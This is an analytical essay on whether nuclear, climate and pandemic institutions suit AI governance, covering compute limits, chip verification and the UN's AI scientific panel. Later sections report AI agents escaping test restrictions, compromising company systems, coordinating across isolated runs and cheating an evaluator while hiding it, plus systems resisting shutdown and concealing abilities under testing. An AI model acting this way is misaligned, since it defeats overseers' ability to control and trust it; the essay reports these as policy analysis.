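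Nuclear technology also has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run on fuel far below bomb grade, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep their use of the technology peaceful. The countries receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no such line, because the same model that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

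Defenders of the comparison reply that inspectors should watch the machines instead of the software. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why this could work:

- **Large sites are hard to hide.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the class that drew more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
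- **Owners can keep other people out.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect anyone else who is using it. An idea is much harder to take back, as the American government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict RSA, a method of encryption.
- **Inspectors can count chips.** They can also look up how fast each type works, and so estimate what a data centre could train.
- **Few companies make them.** The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing the main type of data-centre chip.

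Sastry and colleagues compare the nuclear and AI supply chains step by step. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich the uranium for a reactor or a bomb. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train a model that may or may not be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues admit that the match is loose. A chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium, so an agency that tracked chips would be tracking the equivalent of the centrifuges but not the uranium. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than uranium because they are not radioactive.

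To judge whether inspectors could do the job, Baker studied three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest system of checks in each group has had no known major failure, but weaker early systems did fail. Iraq, for example, ran its secret programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The negotiators who designed those inspections had apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would report secret sites and that most countries would find it too hard to produce nuclear fuel without help.

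Baker concluded that two preparations would make checking AI chips about as manageable as nuclear verification had been. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips had been doing without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would have to start with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen quickly later, as they had with nuclear inspections. Companies and armies would worry about spying, but the superpowers had overcome worse fears. They told each other where their nuclear bases were, and when inspectors came to count the warheads on a missile, a soft cover hid the design details. Baker roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear material.

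This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could verify an AI treaty, but it depends on technology that was still at the research stage. It also covers only training on huge numbers of specialised chips. And as Baker acknowledges, a record of no *known* failures leaves out any violation a government kept secret.

### Eight kilograms and 10²⁶ operations

The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. The closest equivalent in AI is a threshold for training compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations above which Belfield would require companies to notify their government.

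To see what that limit means in practice, take the Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose it achieves 40 per cent of that speed in training, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One chip would then need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

which is about 2.9 million days, or nearly 8,000 years. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. With 10,000 chips the job would take 290 days. At 700 watts each, 29,000 chips would draw some 20 megawatts, not counting the power for cooling and other equipment.

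Judged by size, compute is much easier to monitor than plutonium, because eight kilograms of plutonium would fit in a pint glass and a 20-megawatt data centre is too big to smuggle across a border. But 29,000 chips are a tiny part of a huge legal trade. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone had the computing power of 2 million H100s. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use 1.5 per cent of that computing power for 100 days.

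The two numbers also differ because the plutonium figure has a physical basis and the compute limit of 10²⁶ does not. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, and more skilled designers can get closer to it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, would take 6 kilograms of plutonium for a maker with little technical ability and 3 for a very capable one. The official figure of 8 kilograms may therefore be too high, but the right figure must be above zero. As Belfield explains, governments use compute as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. The limit may therefore cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

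### How the limit wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds every year.

| Years since regulators set the limit | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

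Chips also improve. Each chip Broadcom shipped in late 2026 did the work of about 2.5 H100s, so after three years about 430 of them would be enough. An inspector looking for sites with tens of thousands of chips would miss a site that small.

Regulators could lower the limit, but it would then cover many more models. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above that line. Belfield expects the limit to rise over time, so that it always applies to a handful of the most advanced systems. The same limit could not also cover every system with a particular dangerous ability, because it would have to fall over time to do that.

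Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may delay people from getting a dangerous ability rather than prevent it, so society would have to use the extra time to prepare. The newest models will probably still need enormous sites, since developers tend to use any savings to train something bigger. Controls on compute are therefore most useful against a danger that appears first in the largest systems, as many people expect of superintelligence, and much less useful against an ability that smaller models will soon share.

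Remote access creates a different problem, because AI developers routinely rent chips through the cloud and receive the results electronically, whereas enriched uranium has to be physically moved. A registry would show where each chip was but not who was using it. The agency would also need to know who the customers were and how large their jobs were, and a customer with something to hide could divide the work among several providers. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud companies report large training runs. The number of places to monitor is fairly small. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. A provider can also cut off a suspicious customer immediately, whereas plutonium cannot be disabled remotely.

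Some developers will buy smuggled chips instead. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. If each cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 18 months. If their owner waited three years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under three weeks, at the rate of improvement in the table.

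All these difficulties concern people who want to train a model, but someone who obtains the weights, the numbers that training produces, does not have to train it. The result of 2.9 million days of chip time fits in a file that anyone can copy, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues consider this a serious limit to the comparison. People have obtained secret information about bomb design, but a design is useless without the material, whereas weights are closer to the finished weapon.

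Some companies deliberately publish their models' weights, and by 2025 the website Hugging Face offered more than two million models to the public. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer, where no cloud provider can see what the user does. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a government that detects a dangerous new hacking ability in a closed model has about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

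A compute limit can still give early warning. An agency that knew about a large training run could test the model before its developer released the weights, while the release could still be prevented. That would do nothing about weights already in circulation. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restrictions on open models would mainly drive their users to places that nobody supervises and deepen poor countries' dependence on foreign cloud companies. He would leave the models open and build safeguards into the chips, which would record what they ran. An international body like the IAEA would oversee this. His proposal is an ingenious defence of the nuclear comparison, but hundreds of thousands of people already own chips that keep no such record.

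### General use and private ownership

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn rejected the whole framework in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that nuclear technology has one dominant use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful almost everywhere and is not itself a weapon. In their view, AI may help someone build a weapon, but so may a physics degree, which governments do not regulate as they do weapons.

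They also argued that a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, and that even a crude one changes how other countries treat it. AI is more like aircraft or electricity, where a better version helps but merely having the technology makes little difference. An inspectorate makes sense when there is a threshold it can stop people from crossing, but if every improvement in AI brings a small advantage, it is hard to say where that threshold should be.

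Horowitz and Kahn allow one possible exception, in which a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead and so make AI resemble the bomb. They call the idea ambiguous and unproven. But OpenAI proposed its agency only for superintelligence, so the usefulness of ordinary systems is a weak objection to its plan. The objection is stronger against broader plans. OpenAI's plan still faces a practical problem, because companies would develop superintelligence with the same staff and data centres that serve their paying customers.

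Private ownership also makes AI harder to control. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Unlike a government with a nuclear weapon, which wants to keep it to itself, a company with a good model wants as many customers as possible. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that commercial incentives will spread the technology whatever governments agree to.

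There are two good answers to this. The IAEA already inspects private nuclear companies, as Baker notes, so private ownership does not rule out inspection. And a company can sell the use of a model without giving away its weights, so the profit motive does not always lead to the most dangerous kind of spread. According to Belfield, an agency for the most advanced AI could concentrate on five to ten of the largest firms, so the count of 51 models in 2023 does not show how many developers it would have to watch.

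Horowitz and Kahn's best argument is about chips. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. The firms that dominate chipmaking will not do so forever, and every restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips. Controls therefore give only a temporary lead, and the important question is how to use it. Sastry and colleagues say much the same. The two sides disagree about whether such a lead should be called non-proliferation, but they largely agree about what it can achieve.

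Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do with AI than what they possess. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and to warn each other of risky movements. Governments could give similar notice of large training runs. Another model is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for their companies' activities in space. Such rules are easier to agree on than limits on possession, and they last longer as technology changes. They would be a weak defence against an AI that escaped control, because they bind only the parties that agreed to them.

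### When inspectors are right and nobody acts

An agency might detect a violation and still be unable to stop it. Wasil studied what happened after countries broke the rules of the IAEA and of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has a similar structure to the IAEA and can demand an inspection at 12 hours' notice, but both agencies depend largely on the Security Council and their own members for enforcement.

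The system worked for a time in Iran. Whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council called for sanctions. Iran then negotiated a deal, which took effect in 2016, and it scaled back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018, but other countries continued to support the deal.

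Enforcement went worse in the chemical weapons cases. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia used its position on the Security Council to block stricter measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. It imposed sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation. Any AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have the same weakness, since the United States and China both have vetoes.

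In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Brundage, who likes the idea of an IAEA for AI, found the episode sobering because inspectors had access and hardly anyone doubted their main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling". He thought the war might not have happened if the 2016 deal had survived. But he concluded that such an agency could be necessary but not sufficient, since it cannot tell governments what to do about a country that refuses to comply.

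Brundage also saw a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, but they could not see whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether they had. An AI agency might track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing research. He thought tracking the ten largest would be manageable, but the top hundred would be much harder and the top thousand harder still.

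Lack of time could be the worst difficulty. Nuclear experts call the interval between deciding to build a bomb and having one "breakout time". The Iran deal aimed to keep it at about a year, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks it could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some dangerous changes in AI, though he stresses that nobody knows. He hopes AI systems could help inspectors keep up, if governments could trust those systems.

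Wasil accepts that no treaty will keep every country in line forever, but argues that one might hold for 10, 30 or 50 years while scientists work out how to make superintelligence safe. Inspections can also help without any punishment to back them up. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA treats the risk of early detection as a deterrent in itself, which should grow stronger as the agency's detection improves, although nobody can measure the effect.

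These defences of an imperfect agency are reasonable and would be enough for most dangers, but a record like the IAEA's may not be good enough when the danger is extinction. Afina and Lewis call that record "extraordinarily successful" even though North Korea built a bomb, which is fair because the world survived the failure. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Krueger believes, a single failure of that kind could cause human extinction.

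### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz has made the broadest attempt to find out what the comparison is useful for. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace", and then followed up the references in the works found. Hatz included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, but excluded any that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI.

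Forty-three works met these criteria, but a study that found no lessons in nuclear history and offered no advice would not have qualified. The review is therefore better evidence of what lessons people draw from the comparison than of how often the comparison succeeds.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. Those on the early development of powerful technologies deal largely with secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI laboratory should not leave safety research until the last moment in the belief that it could stay far ahead of its rivals, since even wartime security had failed to keep the Soviets far behind. The works in a second area, international security, cover deterrence and competition between the great powers.

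The works on international institutions repeat many of the objections to an IAEA for AI, and several propose a mixture of bodies instead of a copy of one. The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, has received less attention from politicians but may be the most useful. Research in this area covers nuclear power stations, whose operators must show that the risks are below a set level, as well as laws on who pays after an accident and systems for reporting near misses. Most of the objections to an inspectorate do not apply to these lessons, because a government can demand a safety case from a company on its own territory without tracking every chip in the world or winning a vote in the Security Council.

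Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, and not only as a source of warnings. Deterrence theory gives researchers precise terms for describing a rivalry, including how it differs from the Cold War. Nuclear history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s serious people, including the physicist Niels Bohr, urged governments to put the most dangerous nuclear work under international control, so a similar proposal for AI has a precedent.

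This is a convincing answer to critics who think that listing differences is enough to dismiss the comparison, but it is less useful to someone who wants to build an agency. Bohr was able to propose international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, which shows that leaders will listen to such an idea, but they did not adopt it. Nuclear history is also a single case, so nobody can test whether what went right was due to inspectors or luck. Hatz adds that the lessons may become outdated. Early works tended to look to the 1940s, when scientists were trying to prevent a danger that did not yet exist, while recent ones more often look to the treaties and inspections that came later. AI may be changing so fast that a different part of nuclear history becomes the most relevant before researchers can publish.

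## Why did governments take the climate panel as a model?

Most of the objections to a nuclear-style agency for AI do not apply to a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because the panel does not carry out inspections or impose penalties. A country can support such a body without opening its laboratories to foreign inspectors. By 2026 there were two bodies of this kind for AI, but no inspectorate.

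### How the climate panel works

The IPCC's members are 195 governments. They decide what the next set of reports will cover and elect a bureau of scientists to oversee the work. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them. The unpaid authors judge how strong the published evidence is on each question and state how confident they are in the answer. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and dealt with over 78,000 comments.

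In the last step, which is unusual, government delegates meet the authors for a week or more and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Every sentence needs consensus, but the authors can refuse wording that the science does not support. In Madrid in 1995, the scientists' draft called the human influence on climate "appreciable", and after oil-exporting countries objected, the meeting settled on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary as a whole, without going through them line by line.

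The panel's process takes years, and its sixth cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. But a government that has approved every line can't easily tell a climate conference that it doubts the findings. The reports aren't binding, and governments negotiate any limits on emissions in separate treaties. The panel worked faster at first, finishing its first assessment in 1990, two years after it was founded and in time for the 1992 climate convention.

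### The proposal of October 2023

Von der Leyen called for a body like the IPCC in September 2023. In October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind then running the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a more developed proposal in the Financial Times for an International Panel on AI Safety. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a summary of the plan. The plan's other backers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.

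They thought lawmakers did not understand what AI was or how fast it was developing, and needed to before they wrote rules. The panel would regularly assess what AI could do, its possible risks and effects, and how soon these might arrive. Scientists would run it, not diplomats or political appointees.

The plan kept the IPCC's main product, a regular and independent summary of the research, but gave governments a smaller part in writing it. It also called for estimates of timing, which are harder to make for AI than for the climate. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody has an equation for predicting when AI developments will occur from the quantity of chips.

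Suleyman and Amodei were both selling AI, and it would have suited their companies if regulation had to wait for a panel's report. But the panel would also have opened the companies' claims to outside scrutiny, so self-interest is not a complete explanation.

### The International AI Safety Reports

Sunak took up the idea within days, and the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to commission a report under Yoshua Bengio. The body they created was smaller than a standing panel. It had a chairman, writers, advisers and a secretariat that Britain supplied.

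An interim version came out in May 2024. According to Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, more than 70 experts contributed, including 26 senior advisers and 32 experts nominated by the participating countries. They covered bias, disinformation, national security, economic disruption, environmental damage and loss of control. The report had 40 pages of citations and, at the governments' request, no policy recommendations.

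Bengio presented the first full report in Paris in early 2025, on the eve of the next summit. There he warned of a frantic race between technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. A second full report followed in February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi.

Like the IPCC's reports, Bengio's rely on existing research, use experts nominated by governments and do not recommend policies. But they drop the IPCC's requirement that governments approve the text line by line. The countries' nominees comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. This saved a great deal of time, and the interim report took only about six months. A yearly report was still too slow, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025.

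### The UN panel

Only 28 countries and the European Union had signed the declaration at Bletchley, so most of the world had no part in commissioning Bengio's report. Minkara, in a post for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the UN's own panel to a recommendation by an advisory body that Guterres appointed. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body also considered an international agency for AI. It did not recommend one for the time being, but thought states might need a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious.

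The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Guterres proposed 40 members, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The two Americans can serve despite their government's opposition because members sit as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

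The UN's AI panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees fit. Like the IPCC, it synthesises existing research and aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where all UN members are supposed to discuss what to do about the findings. The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue at the same time.

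Governments have no say over the text. At a press briefing on 1 July, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Bengio explained that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences. He cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy separate.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its first report that day. The panel had first met in March, and it produced the report after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. The report is "preliminary", and on its *Preliminary Report* page the panel promises the next annual one for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

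| | IPCC | International AI Safety Reports | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Governments and observers nominate, an elected bureau selects | The chair leads the writers, and countries nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| Subject | Climate change | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
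| Government approval | Summary approved line by line | None | None |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |
| Time between main reports | Five to eight years | About a year, with shorter updates | About a year, with thematic briefs |

The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI excludes military AI from its work, so the panel cannot assess the link between AI and nuclear weapons that Guterres called "deeply alarming" in 2023. States with nuclear weapons could support the panel partly because it would not study those weapons.

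In late November 2026, a UN vote on AI was much closer than earlier ones. A General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), describes the resolution as a Russian draft in support of the panel and the Global Dialogue. The vote shows that support for a scientific panel does not extend to every resolution that mentions one. It is a poor measure of how many countries want the panel itself, because Germany and Spain, both EU members, help pay for its secretariat.

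### Why this model travelled further than the IAEA

A state that accepts a scientific panel only receives a report, whereas one that accepts IAEA safeguards must let foreign officials count its uranium. The American government could vote against the UN's AI panel and lose nothing, and China could vote for it without opening its laboratories to inspection. AI companies gave up nothing either. The UN could also create the panel by resolution, without a treaty that each parliament would have to ratify.

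The panel also suited governments that disagreed about the danger, because those worried about losing control of AI and those worried about being left behind could each expect a chapter on their concern. At the February meeting, the representative of Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted their "fair inclusion" in shaping how the world governs AI and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The panel's report gives a great deal of space to the concern about being left behind. According to the report, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for all other countries. An inspectorate aimed at a few American and Chinese laboratories would have offered developing countries much less.

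Critics of the nuclear model also helped make the case for the climate panel. Afina and Lewis, who had argued that IAEA inspections would not work for software, recommended in June 2023 that any international agency for AI draw on the IPCC and build on the advisory body that Guterres was planning. Governments did something close to this, but it was the least demanding part of the advice. Afina and Lewis also wanted the agency to assist negotiations and carry out long-term research, and they thought it might grow out of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets both standards and regulations. For judging individual products, they looked to the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

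### Is a panel fast enough?

AI changes far more quickly than the climate, so the early chapters of a report that took as long as an IPCC assessment would be out of date by the time it was finished. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If the slower rate continued for seven years, about as long as an IPCC cycle, the length would double 12 times, making it about 4,000 times greater.

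Annual reports reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In one year the same tasks would become three to eight times longer. The panel's first report used figures up to May 2026, and Ressa said in July that this already felt "like a while ago".

The panel's thematic briefs are a better answer. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) broke out of the restrictions on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The panel published a brief on the episode on 21 September, which it could not have done so quickly if 195 governments had needed to approve each line.

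The faster process has a drawback, because governments that have not approved a text are free to ignore it. The panel's report carries a disclaimer that it represents neither the UN's views nor any government's. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments need assessments that reflect political realities. A body that loses the balance, he writes, will "lose authority and wither". The IPCC leans towards the governments, while the two AI bodies lean towards the scientists. Leaning towards the scientists was probably the right choice for a subject that moves this fast, but it means that the panel has to persuade governments after it publishes, whereas the IPCC does much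 of its persuading before.

### Is there enough science to assess?

Climate scientists disagreed about much in 1990. The IPCC thought in its first assessment that it might take a decade or more to detect the extra greenhouse effect beyond doubt. But the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat dated from the nineteenth century, and scientists could at least estimate a range for the warming that a doubling of the gas would cause.

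The study of advanced AI has no such foundation. Bengio told reporters in July that progress might stall the next month or continue exponentially, and that AI might speed up its own development by doing the work of AI researchers. Some people in the companies thought this could be 18 months or two years away, but he called himself "agnostic". The economic forecasts in the panel's report vary just as widely. Conservative ones predict that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply.

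A defender of the panel can reply that mapping disagreement is useful in itself, and the Assembly asked for that. A minister who hears one expert predict that AI progress will level off and another that it will accelerate sharply may be tempted to pick the more convenient forecast. A panel can at least explain that both are plausible and that a sensible policy should work in either case.

The panel calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. The first full International AI Safety Report set out the idea in 2025, and the panel cites the 2026 edition, which repeats it. The two bodies are therefore less independent as checks on each other than their separate names suggest, especially as Bengio leads one and helps to lead the other.

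Secrecy is a more serious problem than disagreement, because an assessment of published research is limited by what people publish. Anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, and they decide what outsiders learn about those models. The panel reports that government experts mostly see whatever test results the developers choose to share.

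Some of the published tests may also be misleading. The panel warns that models can increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may hide dangerous abilities. Climate scientists do not have this problem, because measuring the atmosphere does not change how it behaves.

People who understand the largest AI systems tend to have links to the industry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The panel lists its secretariat's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. A tie to a donor does not prove that anyone influenced what the panel wrote, and excluding everyone with such ties would leave out many people who know the subject. The finding is still awkward for the panel because its main asset is its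 independence.

### Can a panel become a substitute for action?

At the July briefing, an AFP reporter said that many people compared the panel to the IPCC, which had spent decades describing climate change, and that "it didn't work". She asked whether a panel that could not make recommendations would have the same trouble. Her criticism has some support, because annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since 1990. But governments had IPCC assessments available when they agreed the climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and emissions might well have risen further without those agreements.

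Bengio replied that the panel was only half of the arrangement, and that the Global Dialogue had the political task of finding out what states could agree on. He added that scientists, including himself and Ressa, remained free to argue for policies outside the panel. When Al Jazeera's reporter asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine models before their release, Ressa said that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policies.

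This division of labour is reasonable, provided that somebody acts on the reports. The climate panel's reports went to a convention whose regular conferences could adopt binding protocols, whereas the Global Dialogue is only a forum for discussion. The United States, where most of the leading laboratories are, voted against the AI panel's members in February, and in September President Trump rejected global attempts to regulate AI. The report's neutral language has not yet made it usable in Washington.

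A government can also use a panel to appear active. Sunak announced one in the same speech in which he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted understanding to come before rules. Whether that is prudence or delay depends on what governments do once they have the reports. By late 2026 they had received two full International AI Safety Reports and the UN panel's preliminary report and brief, and Guterres had told the July briefing that "we can no longer say we did not know."

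### Extinction and loss of control in the panels' words

Bengio signed the 2023 statement about extinction, but the bodies he has led since then rarely use the word. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 described loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It mentioned extinction as an outcome some experts found credible, along with the less drastic possibility that people would be marginalized.

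The UN panel's July report does not mention extinction in its main text. Its strongest phrase is "catastrophic outcomes", which might follow if AI abilities keep improving faster than ways of managing the risks. The panel's two main examples are that novices might use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or dangerous biotechnology, and that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It reports that in laboratory tests AI systems have already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It does not describe what would happen to humanity if people permanently lost control of AI.

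Bengio went a little further in the accompanying press release. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users. A person could accept that there is no such guarantee and still think the harm very unlikely.

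The September brief is the panel's fullest treatment of the subject. A press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The definition covers anything from a nuisance on one company's network to human extinction. In the release, Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

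The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that the agents communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it considers the incident a warning about one possible route to it. It also points out that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. This reading is careful, because the episode is good evidence that agents can pursue unwanted goals outside the laboratory but very weak evidence about extinction.

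Some critics think even this vocabulary goes too far. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the ordinary remedy of holding companies liable. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had earlier objected that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. The panel did say the immediate lesson of the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and its July report discusses at length how much power a few firms hold. But the critics are right that the emphasis matters, because governments will fund research if they see the agents as the problem, but may make the company pay if they hold it responsible.

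The AFP reporter also asked in July whether the panel should be able to warn that a particular course "could be the end of humanity". Neither co-chair took up the phrase. Ressa had given the most likely reason earlier in the briefing, when she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty scientists who have to agree, she said, "don't drift toward the most alarming claim". Few claims are more alarming than extinction, so its absence from the report is poor evidence of what individual members believe.

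## What did the comparison with pandemics add?

The atomic agency and the climate panel are international bodies, so a government that wanted to copy either one had to persuade other countries. The response to COVID-19 gave governments something they could copy at home. The World Health Organization had estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021, and in 2023 most people could still remember hospitals running short of masks and tests. They could also remember that vaccines had arrived within a year, sooner than many experts expected. The pandemic offered both a warning about poor preparation and an example of a government project that had worked, and Britain made more use of the example.

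### A taskforce copied from the vaccine programme

The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. Its chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who took the job unpaid and reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and that December Britain became the first country to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Tech Monitor wrote in 2023 that the model was attractive because the taskforce could make decisions and investments faster than a government normally can.

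Rishi Sunak had been in charge of the country's finances during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 24 April 2023, as prime minister, he announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers had modelled the taskforce on the success of the Covid-19 vaccine programme. The 2023 statement came out five weeks after the announcement, so ministers cannot have taken the idea from it.

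The April plan was mostly about growth. The taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities for public services and keep Britain competitive, and it would spend its money on infrastructure and on buying AI for the public sector. Ministers cited research suggesting that AI could triple national productivity growth. They also promised work on safety, largely so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to adopt it. The vaccine programme was a model for getting something done quickly, and nobody was likening AI to a virus.

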